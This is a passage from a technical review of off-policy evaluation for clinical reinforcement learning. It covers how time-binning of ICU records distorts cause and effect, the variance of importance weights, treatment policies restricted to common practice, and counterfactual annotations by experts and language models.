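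A second invented example shows how much damage the fault can do. A coin toss decides which of 1,000 patients with low blood pressure get a drug at the start of a block. The analyst uses the blood pressure at the end of the block as the state:

| Pressure at the end of the block | Survived with the drug | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 270 of 300 | 90 of 100 |
| Low | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

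The drug raises survival from 290 of 500 (58%) to 370 of 500 (74%). But within each row of the table, survival is the same with and without it, because the drug works by restoring blood pressure and the analyst has adjusted for blood pressure. An outcome model based on this state gives both "drug for everyone" and "drug for no one" a value of 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%.

Importance weighting gives the same wrong answer. Three-quarters of the patients with normal pressure and one-third of those with low pressure received the drug, so the treated patients get weights of 4/3 and 3. The estimate for "drug for everyone" is (270 × 4/3 + 100 × 3) / 1,000 = 66%. A doubly robust estimator also gives 66%, because its outcome model and its weights both use the same faulty state.

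Testing on other patients does not reveal the error if the analyst prepares their records in the same way. With enough test patients, the estimate will again be 66%, which will look reassuring. A covariate balance check also passes, because after weighting, 40% of both the treated and the untreated patients have normal pressure.

### The cost of using the previous block

Using the previous block keeps later readings out of the state, but it can also leave out the reading that prompted the treatment. In the blood pressure example, the drop to 58 is missing from the state and is counted as a result of the drug, so the drug seems to lower blood pressure.

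*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* measures how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. It identifies 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which they lowered or stopped the insulin after a low reading, with a median delay of 8 minutes. The study found that binning reversed the apparent order of the reading and the insulin change in more than 70% of these cases, and that longer blocks reversed more of them.

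One-hour blocks don't solve the problem because the delays are short. If blocks start at arbitrary times, a reading and a response 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour block 77% of the time and the same four-hour block 94% of the time. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate dose changes into one.

*Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) describes this kind of error as confounding. Doctors respond to particular readings and to when they occurred. If binning removes that information, the analyst can no longer adjust for it. In the paper's simulation, the probability of an action depended on past measurements. When the action's effects were estimated from averages over blocks of 20 or 25 time steps, one of the two estimates had the wrong sign. A model that used the original measurement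 times recovered the correct effects. When the actions did not depend on past measurements, all the models were accurate.

A study can therefore satisfy the condition of no unmeasured confounding in its original records but violate it after binning. Adams, Saria and Rosenblum (2020) make this point in *The Impact of Time Series Length and Discretization on Longitudinal Causal Estimation* and assume the condition only for the finest time scale.

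Blocks can also misrepresent the treatment. *Sequential Regressions for Continuous-Time Causal Inference with Treatment-Assigned-At-Visit Interventions* (2026) simulates patients who stop treatment partway through a six-month interval. The discrete-time method cannot account for the change, and its estimates were biased when the treatment was beneficial but nearly unbiased when it had no effect. The bias generally grows with interval length, because patients may have stopped earlier.

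### Resampled data in two simulators

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, tested the consequences in two simulators, where they could run each learned policy and see how it performed. One was a navigation task in which the policy had to reach a green square on a partly visible grid without entering lava. The other was a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies. There, policies set the insulin infusion for 30 virtual patients for 48 hours each.

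The team changed both simulators so that the time between decisions varied. In the diabetes simulator, each dose stayed in force for a random period of between 10 minutes and two hours. A competent but imperfect policy generated the records, which the team prepared in three ways:

- The unprocessed data kept the actual times of the decisions.
- The interpolated data treated every time step as a new decision, so an infusion that ran unchanged for an hour became six separate choices.
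- The binned data used averages over two or four hours in the diabetes simulator, with each state taken from the previous block. In the navigation task, they kept every second step.

Frost and colleagues trained two offline reinforcement learning algorithms and one imitation method on each version. In the navigation task, only policies trained on the unprocessed data did better than the policy that generated the records. In the diabetes simulator, the two reinforcement learning algorithms also did best with the unprocessed data, followed by the interpolated data, two-hour blocks and four-hour blocks. Resampling lowered performance by up to 60%, and every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the one that generated the records.

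Frost and colleagues propose three reasons. Binning creates sequences that never happened, including averaged doses that nobody gave and responses that come before their causes. Resampling also trains a policy on the wrong decision times. A policy trained to adjust insulin every 10 minutes may choose a high rate because it could soon lower it in training, but in use the patient gets that rate for two hours. Finally, when a policy makes many more decisions, small errors have more chances to build up and take the patient into states that are rare in the records. This could explain why policies trained on interpolated data did poorly even when they could act at every step.

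The team also ran fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) in the diabetes simulator. Its estimates were reasonably accurate for the two reinforcement learning algorithms when the data were unprocessed or interpolated. With binned data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times those of the original policy for policies that only matched it or did worse. This is probably because the algorithms had learned to exploit patterns created by binning, and FQE learned the same false patterns. The interpolated data didn't contain invented averages, so FQE could detect the poor performance of policies trained on them.

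These losses may be larger than they would be in a hospital. The average time between decisions was 65 minutes, so a four-hour block combined almost four decisions, and the simulated patients had few measurements that could make up for the lost detail. But the timing of decisions in the simulation was unrelated to the patient's condition. Real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so losing timing information could do more harm in a hospital. The team did not test importance sampling, which is difficult to use with continuous doses.

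Analysts can avoid fixed blocks by using a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary. For FQE, the regression target becomes

y = r + γ^Δt · Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′)

where Δt is the time until the next decision and r is the discounted reward earned during that time. If γ is 0.99 per hour, a reward one hour ahead counts for 99% and a reward six hours ahead for 94%. Only one of the 50 studies in the review explicitly modelled irregular decision times. The formula corrects the time scale, but the analyst still has to make sure that s contains only information available before the dose.

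### One, two, four or eight hours

Most sepsis researchers still use fixed blocks and must choose their length. Sun and Tang compared four lengths on the same 18,377 intensive care stays from the Boston database. They defined fluid doses per hour, so a given dose level meant the same rate of treatment at every block length. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting in the evaluation, so a policy's value can be read as a survival percentage. The doctors' policy had a value of 94.1.

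The table shows results for policies trained with a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour and tested on data with the same block length.

| Block length | Weighted importance sampling (95% interval) | Effective sample size | FQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.4 |
| 2 hours | 95.2 (92.6–97.1) | 81 | 95.4 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 | 95.3 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 (92.0–95.7) | 306 | 96.7 |

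Weighted importance sampling ranks the one-hour policy first, while FQE ranks it last. All four intervals for weighted importance sampling include the doctors' value. Three of the four FQE estimates lie outside their published confidence intervals, so those intervals don't show how accurate the estimates are.

To compare the policies on the same data, Sun and Tang converted each policy's actions to the block length of the data. A four-hour policy tested on one-hour data repeats its choice four times. A one-hour policy tested on four-hour data also has to repeat its first choice, because the data do not show how the patient changed within the block. Testing on four-hour data therefore removes the main advantage of a one-hour policy, its ability to respond sooner. On four-hour data, FQE gave all four policies the same value, 95.3.

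Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall. On one-hour data, the two-hour policy scored 96.3 by weighted importance sampling and the eight-hour policy scored 93.3, but their intervals overlap and each estimate had an effective sample size of only about 50. The pattern also changed when they used a neural network to model the doctors' behaviour in training the policies. These results are weak evidence for any particular step length, but they give no reason to prefer four hours.

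### Why shorter steps make the weights less stable

Shorter blocks bring the recorded state closer to what the doctor saw, but they also add ratios to each trajectory weight. An 80-hour stay has 10 steps of eight hours or 80 steps of one hour. If the expected squared ratio is 1.05 at every step, the variance of the weights is 1.05¹⁰ − 1 = 0.6 with eight-hour steps and 1.05⁸⁰ − 1 = 49 with one-hour steps. With one-hour steps, the variance would stay at 0.6 only if the expected squared ratio fell to 1.006 per step, which could happen if doctors and the target policy both usually continued the previous dose.

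In Sun and Tang's validation data, the largest effective sample size was about 80 with one-hour steps and more than 350 with eight-hour steps. The pattern in the table looks even steeper, partly because they selected only policies with an effective sample size of at least 40 for one-hour data and 275 for eight-hour data. They also capped the weights at 1.438 to the power of the number of steps. For an 80-hour stay, the cap is about 38 with eight-hour steps and 4 trillion with one-hour steps, so it does little to limit the weights when the steps are short.

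In FQE, shorter steps mean more rounds of regression, each of which can add error. An evaluator can reduce both problems by adding a step only when doctors make a real decision, instead of every hour.

### Checks on the timing

The most direct check is to compare timestamps and count how many doses were given before the latest measurement included in the state. The analyst can also count how many doses share a block with the reading that prompted them, as the insulin study did, or estimate the effect of a dose on a measurement taken before it. The true effect on an earlier measurement is zero, so a clear estimated effect points to a timing error or to confounding.

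Repeating the analysis with different block lengths and starting times can show whether the result depends on arbitrary choices. The result of OVISS, the vasopressin study, was no longer statistically significant when its steps changed from one hour to two. Longer steps may have blurred the decision about when to start the drug, or the hourly result may have been partly due to chance. Even very detailed records need this check. In the HeartSteps activity data, Lee and colleagues found that replacing the original minute-by-minute alignment with the exact recorded time moved people across the step threshold at 1.3% of time points.

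These faults add to the doubts about the AI Clinician's estimated advantage. Validating the policy on a second American database does little to reduce those doubts, because the policy needed the same kind of four-hour states there. The model's close match to recorded mortality doesn't reduce them either, since a model can reproduce the binned records accurately and still get the order of cause and effect wrong. The same concern applies to other sepsis policies learned from four-hour blocks, including the one that Gottesman and colleagues used to test the estimators.

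To find out how much timing errors changed a result, researchers would have to rebuild the states from the original timestamps, retrain the policy and evaluate it on the corrected data. Evaluating the old policy on the corrected data would also show how it would perform with the information a doctor has at the bedside. If the old policy's estimated advantage disappears, the original result depended on how the team prepared the records.

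## Treatment policies designed so that they can be evaluated

Even correct timestamps do not help evaluate a new policy if doctors almost never treated patients as it recommends. In most of the sepsis and stroke studies, researchers learned a policy first and found out afterwards how few patients had been treated that way. Some teams now plan for the evaluation from the start, either by restricting the policy to treatments that doctors already give to similar patients or by collecting extra information about the treatments that patients did not get.

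### Giving advice only where doctors disagree

*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents policies that give advice only where doctors treat similar patients differently, and otherwise leave usual practice unchanged. The study used 15,653 intensive care stays from Boston in which blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg at least three times. The options each hour were fluids, a vasopressor, both or neither.

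For every hour of low blood pressure, the team looked for very similar moments in the records. An action counted as available if doctors had taken it in at least 20 of those moments, and the hour was a decision point if more than one action was available. A clustering algorithm then grouped the decision points. It split any group in which patients who received different actions also had clearly different measurements, because those differences could explain the doctors' choices. This process reduced 102,844 hours to 19 "decision regions", few enough for doctors to inspect one by one.

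The team learned three policies with different rewards and estimated their values on held-out patients by weighted importance sampling. They capped the largest 5% of the weights, which raises the effective sample size. The effective sample sizes were 771, 785 and 705, compared with 1,000 for current practice. The estimated values were −0.44, −0.48 and −0.30, compared with −0.67 for the doctors. These values combine deaths with blood pressure readings, so they don't convert into lives saved.

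Good overlap does not remove confounding. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, so the algorithm estimated little benefit from treating them. The team read the notes of 50 patients to learn why doctors had departed from the policies' recommendations, but the notes listed plans, such as reducing the vasopressor, without giving reasons.

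The team treated each unbroken period in one region as a single decision and labelled it with every treatment given during that period. The longer blood pressure stays low, the more likely a doctor is to add a treatment, so periods labelled "no treatment" tend to be short and include those in which the patient recovered unaided. This could make withholding treatment look better than it is.

### Choosing among the commonest treatments

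Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, start from what doctors do most often. They fit a decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions into groups that doctors treated in similar ways. The policy then chooses among the k commonest treatments in the patient's group, in proportion to how often doctors used them:

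π(a | s) = μ̂(a | s) / Zₖ for the k commonest treatments, and 0 for all others

Here μ̂ is the tree's estimate of the behaviour policy and Zₖ is the share of doctors' choices that the k treatments cover. If doctors gave three treatments to 50%, 20% and 10% of a group, the policy with k = 3 gives them with probabilities of 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%.

The formula makes the loss of data easy to predict. Each matching decision has a ratio of 1/Zₖ, and the expected squared ratio is also 1/Zₖ. Suppose the most common treatment covers 55% of choices in every group (Z₁ = 0.55) and the three most common cover 80% (Z₃ = 0.8). Over a day of six four-hour steps, the effective sample size falls to 0.55⁶, or 2.8% of the records, for k = 1 and to 0.8⁶, or 26%, for k = 3. For 2,297 test patients, that means 64 and 602. The 55% and 80% are invented, but the results are close to what Matsson and colleagues found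 for sepsis.

Their sepsis data covered the first day of illness for 11,482 Boston patients, with the usual 25 dose combinations and a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. They also studied 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic inflammation of the joints, whose doctors chose among eight types of treatment at visits several months apart. The arthritis reward was 10 minus a score of disease activity at the next visit, where 10 is the boundary between low and moderate activity. Because patients stay on the same drug after most arthritis visits, the team used separate trees to predict whether the doctor would change the drug and which new one the doctor would choose.

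The table gives averages over 50 random splits of the data, with values estimated by weighted importance sampling.

| Policy | Sepsis: value | Sepsis: effective sample size | Arthritis: value | Arthritis: effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.6 | 2,297 | −1.1 | 779 |
| Commonest treatment | 74.1 | 64 | 0.7 | 406 |
| Two commonest | 74.6 | 278 | 0.0 | 566 |
| Three commonest | 75.1 | 629 | −0.5 | 639 |
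| Best average outcome among the three commonest | 85.3 | 7 | 3.2 | 17 |
| Four reinforcement learning policies | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 | −1.8 to 0.0 | 3 to 7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Random treatment has the highest estimated value for sepsis, equivalent to 99% survival, but the estimate rests on evidence from fewer than two patients. According to a common rule of thumb, which Rhee cites, the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the records. For sepsis, only the policies with two or three treatments meet this threshold. Choosing whichever of the three most common treatments has the best average outcome raises the estimate but loses nearly all the overlap, even though every treatment it recommends is common.

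The sepsis gain for k = 3 is a rise in survival from 85.8% to about 87.6%. In one test set with an effective sample size of 629, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a single split is not enough to establish a gain of that size. For arthritis, always following the most common choice would lower the average disease score from 11.1 to 9.3. But that choice is usually to continue the current drug, and the patients who match it at every visit are those whose doctors saw no reason to switch. If doctors changed drugs partly because of symptoms or side effects missing from the registry, the remaining patients would look better for reasons unrelated to the policy. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that there may be unmeasured confounders.

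### A language model that proposes sepsis treatments

In November 2026, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* described R-LLMC, a system that combines imitating doctors with searching for better outcomes. The researchers trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict doctors' doses from 20 measurements written out as labelled text. They restricted its output to the 25 dose combinations, so it gives an exact probability for each one. Every four hours, the system samples eight candidates from these probabilities. A separate numerical model, the critic, trained on patients' survival, makes two estimates of each candidate's long-term value. The system sets aside candidates whose two estimates differ widely, unless that would leave none, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Another language model writes an explanation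 afterwards, so the wording cannot influence the dose.

Off-policy evaluation needs the probability that this whole procedure ends in a given treatment. Rank all 25 combinations in the critic's order of preference. Let F(a) be the total probability that the language model gives to treatment a and everything ranked below it, and F⁻(a) the same total without a. With N draws,

π(a | s) = F(a)ᴺ − F⁻(a)ᴺ

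If the language model gives the top-ranked treatment a probability of 0.2, the system picks it whenever at least one of the eight draws produces it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83. If the bottom-ranked treatment has the same probability of 0.2, the system picks it only when all eight draws produce it, which has a probability of 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 400,000. No treatment can become more than eight times as likely as it was under the language model, but the probability of a common treatment can fall almost to zero. The evaluation then gives almost no weight to patients whose doctors chose that treatment.

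The main test used 500 held-out Boston patients, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death. The doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for R-LLMC and 0.667 for the doctors, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). The FQE estimates were 0.685 and 0.567, respectively.

Those estimates have very little support in the data. R-LLMC's effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers limited the ratio at each step to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of the ratios hit one of those limits. Mortality in the test group was 15.2%. If discounting shrinks both policies' values in the same proportion, a value of 0.881 would mean a mortality of about 4%, an implausibly large improvement from adjusting two treatments. The agreement with FQE adds little evidence, because the doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted values.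 FQE's estimate for the doctors' own policy was also 0.10 below the doubly robust estimate, an error almost as large as the 0.118 gain FQE reported for R-LLMC.

Drawing candidates from a model of doctors' behaviour therefore did not ensure overlap. Even a simple numerical model trained only to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small differences from the behaviour model used in the evaluation multiply over about ten steps. The proposal step helped somewhat, since 92% of the ratios hit the cap when the critic could choose freely among all 25 combinations. The language model did not improve the estimated value, which was 0.711 by FQE when the numerical model proposed the candidates instead.

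At a second site, Peking University Third Hospital, the researchers imposed overlap directly. They kept the language model unchanged, refitted the numerical parts on local data, and considered only five vasopressor levels. They then blended the new policy q with the estimated behaviour policy μ:

π = μ + λ(q − μ)

If doctors give a treatment 10% of the time and the new policy gives it 90% of the time, a blend with λ at 0.2 gives it 26% of the time. The ratio then falls from 9 to 2.6. The researchers used the largest λ that passed several checks on validation patients, including an effective sample size of at least 10% at every step and no patient with more than 10% of the total weight. The blended policy's estimated advantage among 571 patients was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This is the more believable of the two results, but the interval includes zero, so it does not show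 that the policy is better than the doctors. The smaller gain may also reflect the different hospital and the narrower choice of treatments.

### Asking what would have happened instead

Researchers who want to evaluate a less familiar treatment can ask an expert, such as a doctor, to look at a patient's record and estimate what would have happened if the patient had received that treatment instead. Tang and Wiens (2023) call this estimate a counterfactual annotation in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*.

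Adding the guesses to the data as if they were extra patients gives wrong answers even when every guess is right. Suppose that, whatever the treatment, a mildly ill patient survives and a severely ill patient dies, so every policy has a survival rate of one half. If an expert adds a correct guess for the first patient only, the data contain two survivals and one death, and the estimated survival rate becomes two-thirds.

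Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each patient's weight between the recorded outcome and the guesses, so that the patient still counts once. When experts have annotated every alternative and all actions share the weight equally, one patient's contribution is

π(a | s) · r + Σ π(ã | s) · g(ã)

where r is the recorded reward for the treatment a that the patient received, and g(ã) is the guess for each alternative ã. The behaviour policy's probabilities cancel out of this formula, so rare treatments no longer produce enormous weights.

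Wrong guesses now bias the estimate directly. For each treatment, the bias is the average error of the guesses times the share of information about the treatment that comes from guesses. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 100 randomly chosen patients out of 1,000, and 60 of them survived. Experts guess that 80% of the other 900 would have survived with the drug, but the true figure is 60%. The estimate for "drug for everyone" is then (60 + 720) / 1,000 = 78%, which is 0.9 × 20 = 18 percentage points too high. Importance sampling without any guesses would have given 60%.

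*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is safer to use the guesses in the outcome model inside a doubly robust estimator. In the example, an outcome model fitted to both the recorded outcomes and the guesses predicts a survival rate of 78% with the drug. The estimator then corrects this prediction using only real outcomes. The model predicts 78 survivors among the 100 treated patients, but only 60 survived. Each treated patient has a weight of 10, so the correction is 10 × (60 − 78) / 1,000 = −0.18, which brings the estimate back to 60%. Mandyam and colleagues prove that this version is unbiased however wrong the guesses are, provided the weights are known and every treatment the policy may use appears in the data. Using the guesses in the weighted part as well brings the bias back.

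The second proviso limits the protection. If no doctor had given the drug, there would be no real outcomes to correct the model, so the experts' 80% would remain unchanged. Experts are therefore most needed where there is no overlap, which is also where their guesses are least safe.

A series of decisions makes the expert's task harder. The guess must cover everything that follows the alternative treatment, assuming that the new policy makes all later decisions. Doctors would find it more natural to imagine usual care afterwards. Tang and Wiens compared the two kinds of guess in the sepsis simulator, with 1,000 patients in each dataset:

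| Information used | Typical error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes only | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| Perfect guesses added as extra patients | 0.128 | 0.09 |
| Perfect guesses, properly weighted | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Guesses that assume usual care afterwards | 0.070 | 0.96 |
| The same guesses after an approximate correction | 0.028 | 0.98 |

The simulator supplied all of these guesses, so the results do not show how well doctors would do. Doctors also could not annotate everything, because with 25 dose combinations and 13 steps, 1,000 patients would need 312,000 guesses. Tang and Wiens suggest training a model on the available guesses to fill in the rest.

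### Language models as annotators

Language models can produce such guesses cheaply. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, November 2025) tested five models: OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had to predict the level of potassium or sodium in a hospital patient's blood after a different dose from the one given. The prompt contained the patient's record and a passage from UpToDate, a medical reference work, on what affects the level. A formula then converted the predicted level into a reward, which was 1 inside the normal range and fell gradually outside it.

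The team first checked predictions for doses that patients had received. They sorted the blood levels into categories, such as below, within and above the normal range, and calculated the F1 score, a measure of correct classification that is 1 when every prediction is right. Scores ran from 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and from 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium. These scores are encouraging, but they do not test the predictions for doses that patients did not receive, since doctors chose the recorded doses to suit each patient.

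To measure how annotations affect off-policy evaluation, Mandyam and colleagues divided the patients into two groups, treated one group's dosing as the behaviour policy and the other's as the target policy, and compared each estimate with the target group's recorded results. Annotations cut the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium when they split patients into low-dose and high-dose groups. When they split patients by sex, the two groups' doses were nearly the same, the error was already close to zero without annotations, and some models' annotations did not reduce it.

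The benefit levelled off at about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium, by which point all the doses were about equally common in the combined data. The team suggests stopping there, and detects that point by measuring how evenly the doses are spread (their entropy). Pooling the annotations of two models did not beat using the better model alone. More annotations reduce chance error but cannot remove a mistake that the language model makes consistently, and an even spread of doses does not show whether the annotations are right.

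Mandyam and colleagues did not know the true treatment probabilities, so they used an outcome model without the weighted correction. Nothing therefore corrects the estimate if the model's predictions are biased. The comparison is imperfect because people who need high doses differ from people who need low ones, so part of the measured error may come from the patients and not from the policies. The potassium reward also penalizes abnormal levels only slightly. A level 1 mEq/L below the normal range can be dangerous but still earns 0.92. Above all, predicting one blood level a few hours ahead is much easier than predicting whether a sepsis patient will survive.

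Guesses about an outcome are easier to verify when the outcome did happen and is described in written records. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) considers programmes such as street outreach to homeless people, where case notes describe a person's progress. A language model labels all the notes, experts label a few, and a doubly robust estimator combines the two sets of labels. The experts' labels can reveal the model's bias, but this check is impossible for a treatment the patient never received, because no notes describe its outcome.

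### What staying close to practice costs

Policies limited to common treatments cannot recommend a new drug, and if nearly all doctors make the same mistake, the policies repeat it. The possible gain depends on how evenly doctors are divided, and it may well be largest where the records contain the least evidence. Suppose survival is 90% with one treatment and 80% with another, in every kind of patient. If doctors use each half the time, giving everyone the better one raises survival by 5 percentage points, and the effective sample size is half the records. If only one doctor in 100 uses the better treatment, the possible gain is 9.9 points, but the evidence comes from 1% of the patients.

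Matsson and colleagues reply that a policy nobody can evaluate has little practical value. Their sepsis results support them, because a hospital that adopted the policy with the highest estimate would treat its patients at random. Their argument is convincing about adopting a policy but less so about research, since a treatment that doctors rarely give may still deserve a trial if there are independent grounds, such as physiology or earlier trials, for thinking it safe and useful. The off-policy estimate for such a treatment adds almost nothing to those grounds.

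Restricted policies are easier to test in one respect, because every treatment they recommend is already in regular use. But a trial would have to enrol roughly 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as the rise in sepsis survival from 85.8% to 87.6%. Hospital records can supply that many patients at little cost, but modest hidden confounding could produce a difference of the same size.
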